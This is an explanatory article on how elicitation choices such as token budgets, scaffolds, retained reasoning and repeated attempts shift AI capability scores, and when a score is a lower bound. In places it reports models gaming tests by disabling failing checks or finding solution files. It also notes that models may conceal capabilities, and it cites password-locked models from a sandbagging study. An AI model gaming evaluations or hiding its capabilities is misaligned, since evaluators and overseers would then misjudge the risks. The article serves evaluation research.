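# Reporting AI capability estimates that depend on elicitation: lower bounds, ranges and uncertainty

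## What does a capability score estimate?

An AI capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and publishes how many it solves, usually as a percentage. AI companies test their own models this way before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run these tests too. The results matter because some developers and regulators require extra safeguards once a model reaches a set capability level, called a threshold, and a test score is often part of the evidence for whether it has.

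A capability score depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran it. The same model can get a different score, occasionally a very different one, if the tools, the budget or the scoring rule changes. So evaluators have to define the quantity a score is supposed to estimate before anyone can say how uncertain the score is.

### From a model to a score

The models are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The evaluator chooses nearly everything after that. The task suite is the collection of problems, such as multiple-choice questions, programming jobs and simulated break-ins to computer systems. For longer tasks, the evaluator puts the model inside a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), a program that lets it act in steps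 and use tools. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. A token budget caps how much text the model may process or produce on a task, including its intermediate reasoning. Scoring rules determine whether the result counts as a pass or a fail.

A protocol is one fully specified way of running and scoring a model on a set of tasks. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It lists what a protocol has to settle: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Scoring can err in the model's favour. The guide's examples include models that search for the answers online, disable a test they are failing or find a solution file in the test environment. A cheating run is an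 attempt that scores as a success by exploiting the test or breaking the task's rules.

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does after training to draw out a model's best performance on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, using scaffolds, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. Larger budgets, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (a further round of training on chosen examples) are also forms of elicitation.

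The token budget is the simplest example of how a protocol can change a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running language models, describes an experiment that tested one model on one mathematics benchmark under different token limits, with the same prompts and scoring rule. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The shorter limit cut off almost every response before the model reached an answer.

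*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a run of the SecEval benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% without producing any answers. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but the service the auditors used to access the model rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring program treated these messages as answers, searched them for the letters A to D and found occasional matches. When the auditors raised the limit to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

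Anyone who read the transcripts would have caught both faults. A budget that is merely tight is harder to notice, because the score it produces looks plausible. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies how results change with the amount of computing a model may use while working on a task. It warns that many evaluations still use a single restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the set-up rather than the model's underlying capability.

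### Three target quantities

Whether a score is too low depends on the target quantity, which is the capability that a report claims to estimate. At least three target quantities are in use. We can distinguish them using s(P), the share of tasks that the model would solve in the long run under protocol P.

*Success under one fixed protocol* is s(P) for a single named P. It suits comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, because the conditions stay the same. It also suits questions about ordinary use if the protocol resembles ordinary use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that elicitation does not always aim at the upper limit of a model's capability; an evaluator who wants to know how a customer-facing assistant performs should approximate the conditions customers will meet. Even for these uses, if the prompt works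 badly with a particular model, the score is little evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

*The best success that an actor with given resources could reach* is the highest s(P) among the protocols that this actor would have the resources and knowledge to run. Questions about misuse usually take this form. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI as requiring signatories to use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use. The AI Security Institute separates three ways in which actors differ: their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the output, and their access to computing power. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity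 Agents* (2025) specifies one actor, an attacker with a bounded compute budget and no outside help, who can use that budget to improve the agent in advance or to run it during the attack. Without such a description, "what an attacker could do" has no definite value to estimate.

*The best success that anyone could reach* is the highest value of s(P) over every possible protocol, including those that nobody has invented yet. No experiment can test them all. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes using an optimising algorithm instead of a person to search for effective inputs, because a failed prompt, unlike a successful one, doesn't settle whether the model has the capability. A strong model might also conceal what it can do. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the blogger thezvi argued that no test team can draw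 out a model's full capabilities the way internet users will after release, and that developers have to allow for this when they set their thresholds.

For the same tasks and scoring rule, the best score anyone could get from a model is at least as high as the best score a given actor could get. If that actor has the means to carry out the evaluator's protocol, the actor's best score is also at least as high as the evaluator's. Otherwise, it may be lower. For example, a well-funded institute that spends a month engineering its scaffold may measure a higher score than a lone amateur could get.

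The elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and the performance better elicitation would have produced. Its size depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If the target is success under one fixed protocol, there is no gap, because the evaluator ran that protocol. If the target is what a given actor could achieve, an evaluator can, with effort, estimate the gap by trying what that actor would try. If the target is the best performance anyone could achieve, nobody knows how large the gap is.

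### Sampling, protocol and analysis

With the target settled, a score can still miss it in ways that call for different remedies.

Sampling error arises because an evaluation uses a limited number of tasks and a limited number of attempts at each. A different hundred tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different percentage, and so would a second run on the same hundred, because models choose their words partly at random. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about reading small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models answered each question more consistently across attempts, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate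 for the tables should therefore add questions first, whereas repeated attempts at the same questions would help more with the arguments.

NIST also distinguishes two kinds of fixed-protocol success. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of questions from which the test questions might have come. The two estimates tend to be similar, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

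Evaluators usually express sampling error as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions, each with a fresh sample. The 95% describes the procedure, because any one published range either contains the true value or does not, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. The interval allows only for the kinds of variation that the procedure takes into account. If every repetition used the same tight token budget, the intervals would all describe success under that budget, however narrow they became.

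Protocol error needs separate treatment. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) expresses the observed score on a question as the model's capability on that question, plus shifts from the wording, the settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. Adding questions averages out the random error but not a shift that applies to every question alike. Protocol error can also inflate the score. If the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same questions that supply the final score, that score will overstate the model's capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and tells evaluators to keep the tuning questions and the reporting questions separate.

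Analysis is the remaining source of error. Jo and Wilson argue that taking an average is a choice, but it hardly feels like one, which makes analysis the easiest source of error to overlook. They borrow several theories of capability from the testing of people and apply four of them to the answers of seven small open models on eight language tasks.

Classical test theory defines capability as the average score, with every question counting equally. Item response theory assumes a hidden ability θ and gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how strongly success on it depends on ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order but differed on particular results. For example, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category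 task and a sarcasm-detection task, but its ability score was lower on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder and success on hard questions counts for more.

The other two theories describe capability as a profile of separate skills. Jo and Wilson's cognitive diagnostic models assume that an AI model needs all of a question's required skills to answer it. A model that recommends films badly then gets a low social-reasoning score, because the theory has no other explanation for the failure. A Bayesian network of skills adds world knowledge as a skill that films and some other questions also depend on. Under that theory, the same answers gave markedly higher social-reasoning scores, and much of the failure was attributed to missing knowledge. The choice of theory therefore affects whether a reader concludes that the models reason poorly about people or that they don't know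 the films.

These theories are statistical models for interpreting answers, and choosing among them is separate from choosing a target quantity. Jo and Wilson kept the settings fixed and allowed one answer at a time, so all four readings concern what the models did under that protocol, not what a determined actor could have elicited from them.

### The 50% time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret for someone who hasn't seen the tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for risks from autonomous behaviour, converts success rates into a length of time called the 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success, as estimated from a fitted curve.

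METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates a model's time horizon. METR first times contractors on the tasks. They have an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses expert estimates or times from quality checks when it has no reliable ones. The researchers then choose a scaffold for the model on a small development set and fix any spurious failures. Next, they run the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a token limit and a time limit. Before settling the scores, they check whether the token budget was sufficient, search the runs for cheating, and have several people review the suspicious ones.

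The curve comes next. In a 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR gives it as

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is natural, and σ is the same logistic function as before. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

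If h is 2 hours, β is 0.5 and a task takes a person 8 hours, then log 2 − log 8 is −1.386, and multiplying by β gives −0.693. Since e^0.693 is 2, the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. The same formula gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which here is 2 hours divided by 16, or 7.5 minutes. So a model with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate may reliably complete only very short tasks.

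The formula has the same form as item response theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. Using it therefore assumes that tasks get harder for a model as they take people longer. This assumption holds well enough across METR's suite to fit a curve, but it does not hold everywhere. In a post on the measure's limits, METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between models' success and the price of the jobs in SWE-Lancer, a test built on paid programming work, although price should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours. Horizons also vary between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks.

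The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, as readers often assume. An agent that solves a two-hour task usually needs much less than two hours. Succeeding "half the time" describes an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

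METR's confidence intervals are wide. In late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such an interval by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve; the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The researcher who explained the figure for METR said they had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would also change the estimate, though METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. Even with a better curve, the estimate and its interval would still describe success under the protocol that METR ran.

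### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 55% of the tasks in some dangerous field. An evaluator runs a model on a suite of 100 tasks from that field under three protocols, with one attempt per task under each protocol.

| Protocol (invented) | How the evaluator ran the model | Tasks solved cleanly | Further tasks "solved" in cheating runs |
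|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple scaffold, small token budget | 38 | none |
| B | Simple scaffold, ten times the budget of A | 46 | none |
| C | Specialised scaffold | 41 | 9 |

The developer wrote the 55% rule without naming a protocol or an actor, and without saying whether a cheating run counts as a success.

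## How far do results move when the elicitation changes?

In the invented example, a tenfold larger token budget raised the score from 38% to 46%. Published shifts vary widely. METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones, but changing what a scaffold let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra remember raised one of its scores by 80 percentage points. Shifts tend to be large when the original set-up stopped the model from doing something it could otherwise do, such as finishing a long attempt or recalling its earlier reasoning, and small when the evaluator replaces one workable set-up with another.

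### Larger token budgets

The most detailed evidence on budgets comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in June 2026. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software, and FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench contains medical queries, with answers scored against criteria written by doctors.

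Every model ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model (compaction). The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself.

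Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, the system reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The researchers also reused earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

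For each benchmark, the researchers compared the score at the typical published budget with the score at the largest budget they tested. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
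| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average gains hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, for example, the researchers report a gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points, based on only 12 of its problems.

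TerminalBench's small gain came from a budget increase of only 37%. Per tenfold increase, the gain is close to FrontierMath's, though this rate is extrapolated from a short stretch of the curve. The starting budget is also an estimate, because the leaderboards for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or turns rather than tokens. The researchers used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would have used by the time it reached those limits. For TerminalBench this gave a range of 0.9 to 7.3 million, and the table uses the upper end.

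The 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro has to be read the same way. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Larger token budgets therefore do help on software tasks, but on SWE-Bench Pro most of the benefit comes within the first 16 million tokens.

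### Is the curve still rising?

An evaluator who stops at some maximum budget, the cap, wants to know whether more tokens would have kept helping. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates the remaining growth from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2 gives g, the gain in points per tenfold increase. Suppose the model in the invented example had solved 44 tasks after using half of protocol B's budget, and 46 by the end. Then g is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The researchers describe growth as weak if g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

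By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, which seemed unable to get further, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had levelled off at a high score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before the cap when they received no feedback. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

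SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and chance may explain this. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to raise g above 1. FrontierMath is even more sensitive because its 12 tasks give only 60 attempts, so a single late success adds 1.7 percentage points and makes g about 5.5. A single curve is therefore weak evidence on either benchmark. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when every model on a benchmark is still improving, as on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks.

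A low g shows only that more of the same kind of effort would have added little. A different scaffold might still raise the score.

### Long tasks and newer models

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular ran models on cybersecurity tasks with token budgets far above the usual ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models released before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets than those released that month. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that the finding might not extend beyond cybersecurity.

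Longer tasks take more tokens. In the later summary, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled human takes, using its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. The fitted relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget will therefore cut off the longest tasks first.

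The token budget has a large effect on time horizons, because they depend on how a model does on long tasks. AISI estimated that the best models on its narrow cyber tasks had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend in horizons for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. A low fixed budget can therefore make each model look weaker than it is and progress look slower.

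*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates three kinds of improvement in newer models: solving more tasks at least twice, solving those tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on five, and used significantly fewer tokens on only four. A token budget that was more than enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, because the new model can attempt longer work.

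### Repeated answers and parallel attempts

An evaluator can also let a model try again. The same study measured how much scores rose from the first answer to the best of several, with and without feedback. It also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

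| Benchmark | Repeated answers, no feedback | Repeated answers, with feedback | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed with tokens beyond the typical budget, but rose 13 to 16 points when the model could submit again. HealthBench scores also rose when the model could answer repeatedly. These HealthBench figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because here the researchers converted the continuous scores to pass or fail, with the median as the pass mark.

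Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so the models could not work through the options. The models took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the total gain on that benchmark, compared with three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

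Whether these gains belong in a capability estimate depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out whether the attack worked, and a programmer can run the tests, so feedback resembles real conditions in those cases. But a person who asks a hard question about chemistry may have no way to check the answer. The scoring without feedback is also generous, because a model gets credit for a correct answer that it later abandoned. When only the first or last answer counted, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro.

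Parallel attempts have the same drawback, since someone has to recognise the one that succeeded. They also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who spent the budget on restarts because they worked best for older models would get lower scores from these newer ones.

### A different scaffold

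METR measures most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, the more elaborate of the two, copies of the model propose several possible actions and rate them, and the agent takes the highest-rated one. Some readers suspected that these scaffolds understated what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex.

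In February 2026, METR tested whether changing the scaffold changes a model's measured time horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then used bootstrapping, the random resampling behind its confidence intervals, to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may well be the better scaffold for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

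These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is better, not the size of the difference. METR's intervals are wide enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The researcher concluded that the choice of scaffold does not make a huge difference for these two models, which seems about as much as the data can support. METR had also tried Codex for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and saw no major improvement.

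A small token budget does not seem to explain the result. The score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed. On AISI's cyber tasks, by contrast, a larger budget raised horizons several-fold.

Judging by the transcripts, the commercial scaffolds may have had no clear advantage because people mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also acknowledges that its versions of both products were rough, and that a model trained specially for Codex might do better in it than GPT-5 did.

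Other comparisons on coding and research tasks have found similarly small differences in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, each in three scaffolds. A model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds on the benchmark's scale, and the ranking of the models never changed. The average of three attempts differed more, by up to 0.055, because some scaffolds gave less consistent results.

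Token use varied much more. Vats and Golev found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens used per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models on 642 tasks, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. A difference in token use can become a difference in score if the token limit is tight. An evaluator who finds that two scaffolds perform equally well with ample tokens should not assume that they would also perform equally well for an actor with far fewer.

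Changing the scaffold can change scores substantially. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, ran eight models in four scaffolds. GLM-5.1's scores varied by less than one percentage point across scaffolds, but the most sensitive model's varied by 22.5 points, and no scaffold was best for every model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites larger gaps from the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard. When a general-purpose scaffold replaced one designed for software engineering, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. Because those figures compare a specialist scaffold with a generalist one, they are weak evidence of how much the choice between two suitable scaffolds matters.

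*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled comparison with preregistered predictions. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The study ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that make the model plan first. On the harder of the two levels tested, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding runs affected by a software defect widened the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 from 14 points to 28. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

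The 28-point gap should be treated with caution. The ReAct scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so the gap combines the effects of planning and tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a planning step may help more when the model cannot reason at length on its own. Even if the three scaffolds were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would differ somewhat by chance.

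Some apparent scaffold effects are caused by technical faults. METR had to re-score some runs because its scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a software component from the one the grader used, and 13 attempts were lost as a result. A scoring rule can also have a large effect when elicitation stays the same. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the same set of mathematics answers scored between 54.59% and 90.37%, depending only on how the scoring program located the final number in the text.

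### What the model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. The score reflects how efficiently the player solves them compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the same model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it grows long. Each headline score is the best across several reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow the two harnesses to be compared at the same setting.

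| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of the harness depended heavily on the reasoning setting, and vice versa. Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by about 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. An evaluator who tested reasoning settings in only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

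The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a larger budget does not explain the higher score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the likely cause, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

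Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An outside evaluator who wants to know what a capable user could get from Astra should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score, because such a user would have those features.

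### What predicts a large shift?

The most direct warning sign is that many attempts run out of budget. In the mathematics experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of the answers, and the model scored 52%. At 512 tokens, 3% of answers hit the limit and the score was 92%. Doubling the limit again added about one point. On TerminalBench, where every model was still improving at the cap, about a third of the attempts without feedback used up their budget, while none did on HealthBench.

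The type of task also matters. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as it can in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. Most of the results fit this pattern, but they come from only a handful of benchmarks, and METR's software tasks are a partial exception. Task length helps explain the difference, since a budget that is ample for a one-hour task may be too small for a twenty-hour one.

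How much a new scaffold changes the score depends mainly on whether the current one lacks something the task requires. The Standard harness did not provide memory to a model that had to learn over many moves, and the score rose sharply once the model had it. ReAct already gave Opus 4.5 what it needed for METR's tasks, so switching to Claude Code added little. Reading the failed transcripts is probably the best way to tell whether something is missing, because a model that keeps rediscovering the same fact is easy to spot.

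The evidence is against a standard correction, such as adding 12 points to any score from a small budget. The gain from more tokens ranged from almost nothing on HealthBench to about 12 points on FrontierMath, and it varied between models on the same benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, retaining the reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the same multiplier would give GPT-6 Astra an impossible score of about 180%. All these figures are differences between protocols, so they do not give the gap to a model's full capability. Evaluators can measure that gap only in tests on models with known hidden skills.

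In the invented example, a borrowed correction could change the decision. Suppose the evaluator wants to predict the score with ten times protocol B's budget. Adding FrontierMath's 11.7 points to B's 46% gives 57.7%, which is above the developer's 55% threshold. Adding SWE-Bench Pro's rate of about 1 point gives about 47%, well below the threshold. Adding the invented suite's own gain of 8 points between protocols A and B gives 54%, assuming the curve has not started to flatten. The evaluator would do better to run the larger budget on the suite itself, or on a random sample of its tasks if the full run is too expensive.

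## When is a result a lower bound on capability?

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the protocol used. In the invented example, the model failed 62 tasks under protocol A, and at least eight of them were solvable with a larger token budget. Evaluators therefore often present a score as a lower bound, meaning that the true capability is at least this high.

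Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success establishes a capability conclusively. They do not consider a failure strong evidence that the capability is missing, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. Their example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common flaw in how programs handle memory. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

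Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the argument into a formal model. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, with tests for each level. If an AI system's true level is y, every test above y fails, and the tests up to y sometimes miss. The evaluator reports ŷ, the highest level that any test detected. The chance that ŷ comes out no higher than some level x is

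P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Suppose the true level is 10, the safety threshold is 5, and r is 0.5 throughout. The chance that the tests miss the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%, and on average the estimate falls about two levels short. If r drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built the harder tests, the exponent becomes −(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%.

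In this model, the estimate can be too low but never too high. This depends on the assumption that the tests give no false positives, which Bova and colleagues made to keep the mathematics tractable. They acknowledge in a footnote that it may not hold in practice. The paper calls the estimate's bias positive, but defines bias as the expected estimate minus the true level, which makes it zero or negative.

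### What "at least X" assumes

Suppose an evaluator measures success under a protocol P and claims that the target quantity is at least that high. Sampling error can push the score either way, but even without it, the claim holds only if the successes are genuine, the actor in question can run P or something as good, and the test tasks are at least as hard as the tasks the claim is about.

What counts as genuine depends partly on definition. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt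 could tell the model to translate like a professional, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. If the question is what someone with a dictionary could do using the model, however, the dictionary belongs in the protocol.

A success can also be luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing, so a score of 25% does not show that it knows a quarter of the material. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts can produce the solution, but that one success is little evidence that anyone could rely on the model for the task.

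### How a score can come out too high

Cheating runs are the most obvious problem. In the invented example, counting the nine cheating runs under protocol C as successes would give a score of 50%, but that is not a lower bound on the model's ability to do these tasks, because the model did not do them in those nine runs.

Leaked test items have a similar effect. If the solutions were in the training data, the model may be recalling them. Signs of this include long verbatim quotations from a published solution and a high score from a model that seems not to understand the problem. Suppose the solutions to ten of the 100 invented tasks had leaked, and the model solved all ten under protocol B. Without them, its score is 36 out of 90, or 40%, instead of 46%. The 46% might still be accurate for those exact tasks, but not for new tasks of the same kind.

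Feedback on whether answers are correct can also raise a score above what a real user would get. For example, someone who cannot check the answers would not get the large gains that this feedback produced on Humanity's Last Exam.

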